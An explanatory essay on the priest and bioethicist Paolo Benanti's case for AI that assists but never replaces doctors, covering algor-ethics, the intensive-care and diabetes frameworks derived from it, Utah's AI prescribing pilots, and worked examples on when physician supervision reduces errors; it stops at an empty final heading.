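# Paolo Benanti on AI in medicine and bioethics

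## Benanti's path from bioethics to AI and his role in the Pontifical Academy for Life

Paolo Benanti is an Italian Catholic priest, moral theologian and bioethicist who advises the Vatican on artificial intelligence (AI). He was born in Rome in 1973 and belongs to the Third Order Regular of St Francis. Hospitals now use AI programs to read scans, estimate a patient's risk and suggest treatments. Benanti holds that these programs should help doctors make decisions but never make the decisions for them. His wider programme, which he calls algor-ethics (*algoretica* in Italian), is to build ethical criteria into the design, training and use of algorithms.

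Benanti came to AI through bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. His main institutional tie to that field is the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory academy on bioethics. At an Academy press conference in 2020, he made the case for algor-ethics to journalists.

### Engineering, theology and the cyborg

Benanti took up engineering after secondary school, then made a different choice of life that led him to theology and the humanities, as he recalled in *L’intelligenza artificiale cambia il modo con cui facciamo tutte le cose* (2020), an interview with FBK Magazine, published by the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research foundation. His *Curriculum vitae*, which he updated in June 2022, lists no engineering degree. After a secondary-school diploma in 1993, it lists a first degree in theology at Assisi (2001–2006), followed by a licentiate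 in moral theology (2006–2008) and a doctorate (2009–2012), both at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome.

In his doctorate he tried to join the two halves. His thesis was about the cyborg, the human body combined with technology, and its Italian subtitle translates as "body and bodiliness in the age of the posthuman". He told FBK Magazine that Georgetown University in Washington welcomed him during this work and that he saw biotechnology and digital technology first-hand there.

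Benanti wrote about medicine and the body well before he wrote about AI. A 2008 essay treats the body as the "sacrament of the person" and shares its subtitle, "notes for a biomedical anthropology", with his 2009 book *Vivere il morire* ("Living dying"). In 2010 he proposed vulnerability as a structural category for bioethics, and in 2013 he published on euthanasia and palliative care. His work on human enhancement, the use of medical technology to improve healthy people, seems to have led him to AI. He wrote a book with Massimo Reichlin in 2014 on drugs that sharpen the mind, and a chapter in 2015 on the shift from a medicine of health to a medicine of lifestyles. Another 2015 publication, an article on moral calculation and the limits of quantification, mentions algorithms in its title. The first title on his publication list to name artificial intelligence dates from 2016, when he also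 published an introductory book on bioethics. By 2018 he had used the term *algoretica* on a book cover, in contrast to *algocrazia*, rule by algorithms.

At the Gregorian, Benanti taught sexual morality and bioethics, and later neuroethics and the ethics of technology and AI. His speaker biography for the *RISE AI Conference*, from the Lucy Institute at the University of Notre Dame, and the profile *Paolo Benanti*, from Georgetown's Berkley Center, both date his time there from 2008 to 2025. His curriculum vitae gives October 2009 as the start, and October 2008 as the start of his posts at two smaller church institutes, in Assisi and Anagni. He is now an associate professor at LUISS, a university in Rome.

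Benanti has also held government and United Nations roles on AI, none of them medical. He joined a task force on AI for Italy's digital agency and, in late 2018, a group of thirty experts who were to draft the national AI strategy. In 2023 the United Nations Secretary-General chose him for an advisory body on AI governance. He also presides over an Italian government commission on AI and journalism.

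### The Academy and Benanti's standing in it

Pope John Paul II founded the Pontifical Academy for Life on 11 February 1994. Under its current rules, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), it aims to defend and promote the value of human life and the dignity of the person. Its work is mainly scientific. It studies problems in medicine and law that bear on human life, trains people in bioethics, and informs Church leaders, health organisations and the public of its results. Up to seventy ordinary members meet in a yearly general assembly, where they present papers, debate and vote.

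Members of the Academy need not be Catholic, but new ones commit to promoting the value of life and human dignity as Church teaching interprets them, and they can lose the title for a public act plainly against those principles. Members still speak for themselves in lectures and interviews. Benanti made only some of his statements about medicine at Academy events, and his membership does not make any of them the Academy's position.

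AI was a late addition to the Academy's work. In *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (Paglia, Benanti and Carrozza, 2020), Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, told journalists that Pope Francis had asked it to widen its idea of human life and to reflect on emerging technologies. It took up life in the technological era in 2017, robotics in 2019 and AI in 2020, while continuing to work on abortion, euthanasia and stem cells. According to Aleteia (2026), some observers saw Francis's 2016 changes to the Academy, and certain appointments that followed, as a break with John Paul II's legacy in bioethics, a reading that Francis always contested.

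Benanti joined the Academy during this period, becoming a corresponding member in 2018. Under the present statutes, the Academy's governing council chooses corresponding members. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2021) records that Francis made him an ordinary member on 12 February 2021. Only the pope can confer that rank. Published descriptions of Benanti's position differ, partly because it changed and partly because they conflate separate Vatican roles. In a statement carried by Vatican News in *Pope names new members to Pontifical Academy for Life* (2021), the Academy's leaders welcomed his appointment and said that he and the engineer Maria Chiara Carrozza would bring new skills on technologies and their implications for ethics and health.

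FBK Magazine and the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica add that he has a mandate for AI. The statutes contain no class of member with such a mandate, and the 2021 notice does not mention one, so the phrase probably describes a field of work that came with his membership. The Notre Dame and Georgetown biographies call him a "Vatican consultant on AI", which is not an Academy title. He was formally appointed a consultor in November 2019, but to the Pontifical Council for Culture, a different Vatican body.

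It is less certain whether he is still a member. According to Catholic News Agency, the 2016 statutes replaced life membership with renewable five-year terms. The 2026 statutes keep the five-year terms and allow ordinary members to be reappointed until they turn eighty. A term that began in February 2021 came up for renewal in February 2026. The Lucy Institute biography lists him as a member but gives no term. It includes his departure from the Gregorian in 2025, but it may still predate the renewal date. His biographies mention no other bioethics body.

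### The 2020 assembly and the Rome Call

The Academy devoted its February 2020 general assembly to "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health". The programme (Pontifical Academy for Life, 2020) has sessions on all three subjects. Benanti spoke in the ethics session on the first afternoon, directly after the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. His talk was titled "AI: Theological and Anthropological Questions". Other speakers covered medical topics the next day. For example, the public-health professor Walter Ricciardi spoke on health care and Alexandru Floares on cancer. The jurist Federico de Montalvo discussed the reuse of health data.

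Benanti had spoken more directly about medicine the day before, at the press conference. He said AI systems could already diagnose more accurately than an average doctor, at least in some disciplines or for some diseases, but their ability to explain their results had not kept pace: "the most efficient algorithms are the ones we understand the least." He then asked what certainties people should have before they let a machine "choose who should be treated and how". He began his answer by distinguishing the values of good and evil that guide people's choices from the numerical values that a machine uses. For machines to support people and never replace them, he argued, someone has to express ethical values through the numbers fed to the algorithm, and so make judgements of good and bad "computable".

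A computable ethics seems to conflict with Benanti's warning, a few sentences earlier, that turning human problems into statistics and equations creates the illusion that computers can solve them. The two claims are compatible if the encoded values limit what the tool can do while a person keeps the judgement. That is the most natural reading of his condition that the machine must never replace the human being, but he did not describe how anyone would encode the values.

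Later that year, in the interview with FBK Magazine, he defined algor-ethics as developing "algorithmic tools to manage ethically sensitive dimensions" of a machine equipped with AI. He said that ethical choice is distinctively human but must to some extent become a competence of the autonomous machine. His first example was a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and has to "choose" whom to sacrifice. The car's situation leaves no time for a person to step in, but most medical decisions do, so the example gives little support to handing clinical choices to software. In his second example, two doctors offer the same patient different diagnoses or treatments, which he observed does not mean that one is right and the other wrong. This case makes ethical choice look harder to encode, because a programmer who had to write down the correct choice would be picking between defensible ones.

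Carrozza, then a professor of industrial bioengineering in Pisa, gave the most detailed medical principles at the press conference. She said that medicine is a human prerogative, that AI is a tool that supports the professional, and that its use must not become a way to reduce the doctor's responsibility. Benanti's position is close to hers.

The event closed on 28 February with the signing of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary commitments on ethics, law and education. According to *Renaissance*, a Rome Call page about the closing congress, the meeting issued six principles that the Call then brought together: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Benanti told the press that IBM and Microsoft would sign alongside the Academy. Paglia said that the Academy had proposed the document but that it was "not an official text of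 the Academy", and that signing it with companies created no exclusive partnership. The Call applies to AI in general and sets no clinical standard. In the FBK interview, Benanti said that launching ethical or legal demands and expecting them to come about "does not work". He said companies have to put them into practice and somebody has to watch over the agreement.

### Terms used in the debate on medical AI

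Hospitals meet these questions mostly through clinical decision support systems, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis or treatment. Human-in-the-loop, which Benanti used as the title of a 2022 book, means that people help train an AI system or check its outputs. A radiologist does the first by labelling scans for a developer and the second by reviewing the program's reading of a patient's scan. Algorithmic stewardship is an institution's continuing oversight of an algorithm, from its training to its use on patients. One problem for such oversight is domain shift, a difference between a model's training data and the patients a hospital uses it on. For example, a program trained on adults may do badly with children. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Informed consent is a patient's voluntary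 agreement to care after a clinician has explained what matters to the decision.

### The Academy on medical AI since 2025

The Academy returned to medicine in November 2025 with a congress in Rome, "AI and Medicine: The Challenge of Human Dignity", organised with the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations. The Holy See Press Office's *AI and Medicine, the challenge of Human Dignity* (2025) announced 26 speakers over two study days. It names only the two organisations' presidents and two other participants in the closing press meeting, the theologian Theresa Lysaught and Otmar Kloiber of the World Medical Association. Benanti is not among the four, and there is no basis for attributing the congress's conclusions to him.

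Pope Leo XIV (2025), in his *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants*, acknowledged the significant benefits of technology for medicine and put the personal relationship between patient and carer at the centre. He wrote that medical professionalism needs expertise but also the ability to communicate and be close to others, and that it "can never be reduced merely to solving a problem". He also wrote that devices must not detract from the relationship between patient and carer. Benanti's emphasis in 2020 was different, as he had asked when a machine may choose a patient's treatment. The pope was concerned with what happens between patients and the people who care for them, which a hospital could neglect even if its doctors made every final decision.

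In 2026 Pope Leo named Andrea Ciucci chancellor of the Academy. Ciucci is also general secretary of the RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican institution for the ethics of AI, as Catholic World Report notes in *Pope Leo names Father Andrea Ciucci chancellor of Pontifical Academy for Life*. In May Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal teaching letter) that deals at length with AI. The priest and writer Antonio Spadaro applied it to hospitals in a November lecture in Pavia. In *Intelligenza Artificiale e Cura medica*, Spadaro (2026) granted that well-directed systems can bring a diagnosis forward, prevent an error or give a provincial hospital skills that only a few centres used to have. But he saw a danger that patients would be reduced to a risk score or a flow to be cleared.

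In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his address to an Academy meeting on AI on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) said that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. His examples were lists of suspects, border databases and autonomous weapons, so the passage does not settle how much a doctor may leave to a diagnostic program. He added that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that what is missing is institutions able to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent supervision and remedies for those whom AI harms.

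## Benanti's case for AI that assists the doctor

In a December 2019 interview with Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, Benanti said that AI is valuable when it helps a doctor decide, but dangerous when hospitals use it only to save money by replacing a human act. He also expected doctors who use AI to displace those who do not.

A February 2020 article in the magazine Panorama della Sanità gave the position a more practical form, in which AI tools search the medical literature, hospitals train staff to use them, and the clinician makes the choice.

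At a conference on 11 December 2019 at the Policlinico Gemelli, a university hospital in Rome, Benanti gave a reason for keeping the choice with a person. According to Policlinico Gemelli's *Intelligenza Artificiale in Medicina*, he said that no AI can take the place of a person, because AIs are "something" and not "someone". This argument depends on what a program is rather than how skilled it is, so it would not be weakened if a program diagnosed better than most doctors. Two months later, Benanti acknowledged to the press that this was already true for some diseases. But the argument also needs the premise that only a "someone" may properly decide about another person's care, which he seems to have taken for granted.

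He told the same audience that AI systems have "agency", meaning that they can make choices without human supervision, which was why he wanted ethical values built into the software. Those values matter even when the doctor makes the final decision, because software determines much before any doctor looks at the result. For example, a program that sorts scans by urgency determines whose scan the radiologist reads first, and the radiologist's final decision on each scan does not undo that order.

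Other speakers broadly agreed. The moral theologian Mauro Cozzoli said that AI tools can benefit patients as long as doctors with technical and ethical training control them. Sandra Zampa, then a junior health minister, repeated Benanti's remarks on agency almost word for word. She also welcomed the savings AI would bring, but warned that it would require a large investment in staff training. A health service that took the savings without training its staff would be close to the danger Benanti described in Avvenire.

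### Prediction without explanation

In his 2018 book *Le macchine sapienti* ("Knowing machines"), Benanti gives a different reason for caution, based on the kind of knowledge that AI produces. *Intelligenza artificiale e pratica medica* (Buzi, 2025), an Italian law article, uses the book to explain how machine learning changes diagnosis. Doctors traditionally reason backwards from signs and symptoms to a cause. Older medical software, known as expert systems, applied rules that people had written, so a doctor could retrace its steps. A machine-learning system instead finds patterns in a large set of examples and uses them to predict.

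In the passage that Buzi quotes, Benanti writes that the correlation between two quantities of data is now what counts, without a coherent theory to explain it. He argues that technology has gained an ability to do things without a matching gain in the ability to know and explain. He calls the accompanying faith in data "dataism".

Suppose a program finds that patients on a certain drug die more often than others. The drug may be harming them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. The correlation is the same either way, but in the first case the doctor should stop the drug, and in the second stopping it could be fatal. Buzi points out that making the program transparent does not solve this, because a doctor who can follow every step of the calculation still has only a correlation.

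This may be the best support for Benanti's position, since it identifies work that a more accurate prediction does not do. But his contrast between correlation and theory is too sharp. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it works. To treat someone, they need good evidence that the treatment causes the improvement, and a controlled trial can supply that without a theory. The book is not hostile to medical technology. Buzi cites it on wearable devices, which let doctors monitor patients outside hospital and help patients keep to their treatment.

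Benanti has continued to address medical audiences. He was the main speaker at a seminar in a Verona hospital on 24 November 2023. The programme, Università di Verona's *Curare al tempo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2023), gives him 45 minutes. According to the university's news site, Univrmagazine, the seminar was to cover the ethical problems of AI and of the new ways of organising care that come with digital medicine. Neither page records his argument. Università di Padova's *L'intelligenza artificiale in medicina* (2024) announces a public session on 3 May 2024 with Benanti and Marcello Ienca of the Technical University of Munich.

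### Why intensive care is a hard case

In *Algor-ethics* (April 2024), Montomoli, Bitondo and colleagues work out what Benanti's idea would require of a hospital that uses clinical decision support in intensive care. Benanti is the twelfth of thirteen authors, several of whom work in anaesthesia and intensive care and probably supplied the clinical detail. The phrase "techno-human condition" is closer to Benanti, who used it in the subtitle of a 2018 book. The article is a perspective paper, based on existing research, and reports no experiment. Its framework is a proposal, and the authors did not test whether a hospital that adopted it would treat patients better.

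Intensive care looks like a natural place for AI because monitors, scanners, ventilators and dialysis machines produce more data about each patient than a doctor can take in. Hospitals store this data in electronic records that weren't designed for quick decisions. But when the paper appeared, most AI tools for intensive care were still prototypes, without certification or validation on patients outside the data used to develop them.

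The ethics are harder in intensive care, where the specialist leads a team and often has to act fast on limited information. The patient may be unconscious, and there may be no time to consult even close relatives. Some decisions are whether to resuscitate a patient or withdraw life support. Elsewhere in medicine, patients can object to a recommendation that ignores what they want, but in intensive care the doctor may be the only person who can object, and simply following the software removes that check.

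Montomoli and colleagues also have doubts about the partnership they recommend. They think that a clinician working with an AI system probably doesn't get the benefit people expect from two heads working together. The system draws on a mass of data in ways the clinician cannot easily interpret, and time pressure makes the imbalance worse. They fear that doctors could become "passive executors" who reason less well, lose motivation and depend more on the technology. This is a serious concession for a position that rests on the doctor's judgement, because the tool could weaken the skill that is supposed to control it.

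### Where the errors come from

Montomoli and colleagues first discuss bias that comes from the data. Hospitals follow different protocols and record things differently, so a model trained on one hospital's records may do badly with another's. Because making every hospital work the same way would be impractical, they prefer software that extracts records from each hospital, converts them to a common format and loads them into a shared database. A developer could then combine blood tests reported in different units, for example, without asking any laboratory to change its practice.

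Building a model adds further problems, because developers have to decide how to handle missing values, which patient characteristics to include and what to do about groups with few patients in the data. A model may also link a poor outcome to ethnicity when part of the explanation is poverty or education, which hospitals do not routinely record. Montomoli and colleagues recommend fairness audits, which measure a model's performance separately for each patient group. An audit should check whether the model ranks sicker patients above healthier ones and whether its risk estimates are accurate (about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should fall ill). They do not think audits are enough. They also argue that strict data protection can hold back tools that would help patients.

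A model that passes these checks can still fail on new patients who differ from those it was trained on, a problem called domain shift. Their example is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In prerenal injury too little blood reaches the kidneys, while in intrarenal injury the kidney tissue is damaged. A model trained mostly on prerenal cases may miss intrarenal ones.

Suppose that a hypothetical program detects 90% of prerenal cases and 50% of intrarenal cases. At the hospital that developed it, 80 of every 100 patients with kidney injury have the prerenal kind and 20 the intrarenal kind, so the program detects 72 of the first group and 10 of the second, or 82 in all. At a second hospital, with 30 prerenal and 70 intrarenal cases per 100, the same program detects 27 and 35, or 62 in all. The number of missed patients rises from 18 to 38. Doctors at the second hospital who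 rely on the published figure of 82% will trust the program more than they should.

One remedy on the paper's list is to weight the training cases so that they resemble the new hospital's patients. In this illustration, each intrarenal case would count 3.5 times (70 divided by 20) and each prerenal case 0.375 times (30 divided by 80). The developers can then retrain the model without collecting new cases. But the method relies heavily on the original 20 intrarenal patients, and if they were unusual, the weighting makes their peculiarities count for more.

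Domain shift can also develop inside a single hospital, because treatments and equipment change and because the software itself affects the data. For example, if doctors act on a warning and prevent the kidney injury, the record shows a patient who received a warning and stayed well. A later model trained on that record could classify similar patients as safe. Montomoli and colleagues therefore want hospitals to keep checking a tool for as long as they use it.

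The last source of bias is the clinician. The authors use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Urgent work pushes doctors towards fast thinking, which is efficient but prone to error. They also cite experiments in which faulty AI advice misled the people who received it.

### The four requirements

Montomoli and colleagues want hospitals to start from a clinical need and then look for a tool, instead of building an algorithm and searching for a use. They also favor what they call "wayfinding", in which software helps a doctor find the best next step, over software that only predicts a final diagnosis. They reduce algor-ethics to four requirements.

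The first requirement is that AI should be human-centred. It should add to human decision-making without replacing it, and it should address problems that matter to patients. To meet this requirement, a system should "preserve uncertainty in its output" by showing how accurate and precise its estimates are.

Suppose a program estimates a 45% risk of kidney injury for one patient and 2% for another. If it reports only "yes" or "no", with the line at 50%, both patients get a "no". A doctor who saw the percentages might avoid a drug that strains the kidneys in the first patient and give it to the second without much worry. The precision of the estimate also matters, because a doctor can act on a risk of 45% give or take 5 points but has reason to order another test if the margin is 30 points.

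Somebody also has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer injuries but produces more false alarms, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be for the patient. If the tool shows only "yes" or "no", the developer has already made that judgement for every patient, and the doctor who signs the order may not know it. Uncertainty matters so much to Benanti's position because hiding it takes part of the decision away from the doctor, even if the hospital's rules describe the tool's output as advice.

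Showing the uncertainty does not provide complete protection. A program calculates its margin of error using data from the patients it was trained on, so after a domain shift the margin can be wrong too. A doctor with only a minute to act also may not weigh a range of probabilities.

Traceability means that developers document every step from creation to validation, and publish a standard datasheet on what the system is for and how they built it. In the kidney example, a datasheet that gave the mix of cases would have warned the second hospital. Customisation means that a system adapts to the professionals who use it and to the individual patient. The fourth requirement, "adequation", is that the patient's priority should become the algorithm's priority, and never the reverse. This principle is hard to dispute, but it comes with no test, so a developer could claim that almost any product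 meets it.

### Who would keep watch

Benanti and his co-authors compare AI tools to cars, which need drivers who follow rules, as well as brakes and steering, to be safe on the road. For hospitals, the equivalent of those rules is algorithmic stewardship, which technologists, ethicists, regulators and health professionals would share. Each hospital would adapt it to the quality of its data, its technical infrastructure and its staff's familiarity with digital tools.

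The work would take place in a Clinical AI Department, an idea the authors adopt from earlier researchers. Local departments would identify clinical problems, judge whether a project is feasible, develop algorithms and evaluate them in use. They would also prepare their hospital's data for sharing and help staff understand AI. Together, the departments would form a worldwide virtual institution.

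This answer is more practical than most ethical statements on AI, but its weakness is that the same department would build the tools and judge them. A team that has spent two years on an algorithm is badly placed to decide that it should be scrapped. Montomoli and colleagues do not specify who could order a hospital to stop using a failing system, or who would pay for the departments.

The paper's version of "human-in-the-loop" is mostly about training a system and making it usable, and much less about a doctor who approves each output. It has four parts, which the authors take from research on machine learning:

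- In "learning with humans", people and the algorithm share control of the training. The algorithm may select the cases it needs a person to label, or a person may direct the whole process.
- "Curriculum learning" gives the algorithm simple tasks before harder ones, as a teacher would.
- "Explainable AI" makes the results open to interpretation.
- The fourth part, "useful and usable AI", asks whether the tool improves outcomes or efficiency and fits into the working day.

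A hospital could do all of this and still let a program act without a doctor's signature on each case. It could also require a signature every time while using a system that no clinician helped design or can interpret. The human-centred requirement is the paper's main protection for the doctor's decision, but it is milder than Benanti's own statements. Montomoli and colleagues object to giving AI "complete control" and want stewardship to balance human judgement with automated decision-making. Their position allows some automated decisions, while Benanti holds that AI must never decide in the doctor's place.

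### The same ideas in diabetes care

In February 2026, three authors in Rome who had not worked on the intensive care paper adapted its framework to diabetes care. Bemporad, De Domenico and Pozzilli (2026), in *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*, credit Benanti with coining the term algor-ethics and model their paper on the earlier one. Their paper, also conceptual, shows that the idea has spread among clinicians but adds no evidence that applying it improves care.

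| Intensive care: Montomoli and colleagues | Diabetes: Bemporad and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Human-centred: AI adds to human decisions, shows its uncertainty and serves a real need | Human-in-the-loop: clinicians interpret and validate outputs and can override them |
| Stewardship: part of the wider framework, outside the four requirements | Algorithmic stewardship: continuous audits across patient groups |
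| Traceability: documentation of every step and a standard datasheet | Traceability and transparency: also a record of the rules applied and the system's limits |
| Customisation: the system adapts to professionals and patients | Customisation: the system adapts to the patient but stays within the evidence |
| Adequation: the patient's priority becomes the algorithm's | No separate principle |
| No separate requirement: stewardship gives guidance on accountability | Accountability: clear responsibility when AI contributes to harm |

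Human-in-the-loop has changed the most and now means, more narrowly, that a clinician checks what the system produces. Accountability is now a separate principle, and adequation is gone. The five principles also leave out the requirement that outputs preserve uncertainty, although Bemporad and colleagues discuss uncertainty elsewhere and want clinicians to learn to explain it to patients.

A rule that AI should assist doctors is hard to apply to diabetes, because patients manage the illness themselves every day, often with a glucose sensor and software that gives advice between appointments. The patient usually decides whether to follow that advice. Bemporad and colleagues describe a system called d-Nav that adjusts insulin doses automatically and reduces the need for doctors to step in. In a trial it controlled blood sugar better than standard care, so even if it replaces a human act, it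 is hard to see it as the danger Benanti had in mind.

The paper's discussion of eye screening has a similar tension. AI programs can examine photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Bemporad and colleagues report that these programs often correctly identify more than 85% of patients with the disease and more than 85% of those without it. US regulators have approved some of them to work autonomously in primary care, but Bemporad and colleagues write that a clinician should validate the results before anyone acts on them, because the programs still make errors.

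If 100 of 1,000 patients have damage that needs a specialist (again an invented figure), a program that scores exactly 85% on both measures will flag 85 of them, along with 135 of the 900 who do not need a referral. A clinician who reviews the 220 flagged patients can remove the false alarms, but will find the 15 patients whom the program wrongly cleared only by also looking at the photographs of the other 780. By then the program has saved very little work. A rule that clinicians must validate AI results therefore has to specify which results they check, but the five principles do not specify this.

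## Whether a supervising doctor makes AI-assisted care safer

Benanti's position implies that checking a program's results is worth the time it takes, because care is better when a doctor oversees the machine. But developers and some regulators think a program can safely work alone on narrow tasks. The Italian kidney specialist Giuseppe Remuzzi thinks AI already reasons better than the doctors who would check it. The Catholic doctor and writer Paolo Gulisano fears that AI will make medicine inhuman and that doctors are welcoming it.

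### Programs that work alone on narrow tasks

Retinal screening suits a program working alone because the task is to answer one question that has a known right answer. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff and colleagues tested a program on 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics in the US. It detected 87% of those with more than mild eye damage and correctly cleared 91% of the rest, with no eye specialist involved in its decision. Although a perfect specialist would catch the 13% of cases it missed, the program seems much better than the alternative in a clinic where patients would otherwise get no eye examination.

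Some programs now match specialists on treatment too. Bemporad and colleagues cite randomised trials in which software that recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes did no worse than expert endocrinologists. These trials tested advice, so they are better evidence that a program can assist doctors well than that it can work without supervision.

Utah went further in January 2026, when its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. The office can temporarily relax state rules for companies that want to test AI products. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Doctronic had earlier compared its system with clinicians in urgent-care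 video appointments. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the diagnoses matched in four of five cases and the treatment plans were compatible in 99%.

In October a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which AI writes a patient's first prescription for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The state's contract with the company includes a statement that it is not an endorsement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

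Both pilots withdraw doctors in stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives Nolla's own account of its plan:

| Stage | Who prescribes | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | AI, with approval from two doctors | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | AI alone | Every case afterwards, at least weekly |
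| Later patients | AI alone | A 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or escalated case |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), doctors were to review Doctronic's first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, then 10% of cases, and later a random sample.

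Utah therefore treats supervision as probation, which ends once a program has done well enough. Benanti thinks it should be permanent, however good the program's record.

To end probation, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with doctors and have no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each step in writing. But if 3% of patients came to serious harm, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100. A first stage without serious harm therefore cannot rule out a rate near 3%, which would be alarming for an acne cream. If none of 500 patients were seriously harmed, the same calculation would rule out rates above about 0.6%.

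### What agreement with doctors can show

In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the program recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and sent the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, or six or seven cases, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor accepted the renewal in 97% of the 72 cases. Both doctors hesitated in only about two cases, and they disagreed with each other in another four or five. The doctors also thought that 31% of the 28 referrals, about nine cases, were too cautious.

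These figures suggest the program is careful, but they are little evidence of whether the doctors made care safer. They measure agreement with a doctor, so any disagreement counts against the program, even if the doctor was wrong. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the program had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might have no way of knowing. The state has started an independent review.

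The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the renewal pilot immediately. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. On this view, a doctor who only approves the program's output skips part of the job. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That reply addresses the first phase but not the later ones, when most patients will get a renewal that no doctor has seen. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for continued oversight by doctors.

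Michelle Mello of Stanford has raised the concern that once a health system has accepted a program, the company may be able to make substantial changes that receive less scrutiny than the original did, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. One version's record would then be used to justify trust in another.

### Remuzzi's challenge and Gulisano's

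Remuzzi directs the Mario Negri Institute, a medical research centre in Italy. In an October 2026 interview with Vanity Fair Italia, excerpted in Zazoom's *Giuseppe Remuzzi* (2026), he said that AI now surpasses doctors in clinical reasoning, diagnosis and identifying possible treatments. He concluded that doctors have to "work at a higher level", not that patients no longer need them. When the interviewer mentioned AI's mistakes, he answered that many critics do not use it in their daily work.

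In January he had told an audience in Bergamo that AI makes four times as many correct diagnoses as doctors. The figure probably comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), in which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested an AI system on published cases. It solved 80% of them, while general doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors worked without search engines or colleagues, and the cases were much harder than those doctors ordinarily see. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026) reports that a study in Science also found Microsoft's AI more accurate than general doctors, with lower testing costs. That comparison was also a simulation, and it doesn't show how the system compares with specialists or how safe it would be for patients.

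Remuzzi's claim is less damaging to Benanti's position than it looks, because Benanti acknowledged in 2020 that AI could diagnose some diseases better than an average doctor. But it makes supervision harder to defend as a safety measure, because if the program is right more often than the supervising doctor, it is not obvious why the doctor's corrections should help.

Gulisano (2024) objected to what medicine becomes when the machines work well. His article in the Catholic newspaper La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, *Con l'intelligenza artificiale, inizia l'era del medico inumano* ("With artificial intelligence, the era of the inhuman doctor begins"), responded to the head of Italy's medical federation, who had predicted a golden age of medicine. Gulisano saw data replacing symptoms as the basis of medicine. He expected health services to respond to the shortage of doctors with computers that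 diagnose and prescribe automatically. He also suspected that doctors were enthusiastic partly because AI would relieve them of work and perhaps of responsibility.

Gulisano worried most about psychiatry, where he doubted that a chatbot could resolve someone's distress and feared the end of care based on a relationship. Like Pope Leo's 2025 message, this concerns the relationship with the patient, which a rule about final decisions does not protect. But Gulisano was making a prediction, and he offered no evidence that AI had harmed anyone's care. The same newspaper also published a less pessimistic view, *IA utile in medicina, ma l’apporto dell’uomo è insostituibile* (Ciacci, 2025), which called AI useful and the human contribution irreplaceable. That position is much closer to Benanti's.

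### When a second judgement removes errors

The main disagreement about safety is whether adding a doctor's judgement to a good program removes errors or adds them. It can do both, because the doctor may correct a wrong result or overrule a right one.

Suppose a program is wrong about 200 of 1,000 patients. The doctor who checks it catches half of its errors and wrongly overrules 4% of its correct results. The doctor corrects 100 errors and adds 32 (4% of 800), so the total falls from 200 to 132. Suppose a better program is wrong about only 50 of the patients, and the same doctor checks it with the same skill. The doctor corrects 25 errors but adds 38 (4% of 950), so the total rises from 50 to 63.

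Supervision reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the program's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and *w* is the share of its correct results that the doctor wrongly overrules. As programs improve, doctors have fewer errors to catch and more correct results they could wrongly overrule, so whether supervision makes care safer can change from one version of a program to the next. Errors also differ in severity, so a doctor who prevents one death and orders ten unnecessary blood tests has probably done some good.

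Montomoli and colleagues doubted that doctors and AI gain much from working together, and wrote that the benefit depends partly on the task. They responded to this doubt by saying that algor-ethics "works to ensure a meaningful engagement of physicians" with their tasks. That is more of an aim than a solution, because they do not explain how a hospital would keep doctors engaged when the program is nearly always right. Displaying the program's uncertainty could help doctors see which results deserve a closer look.

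### Trials of doctors working with AI

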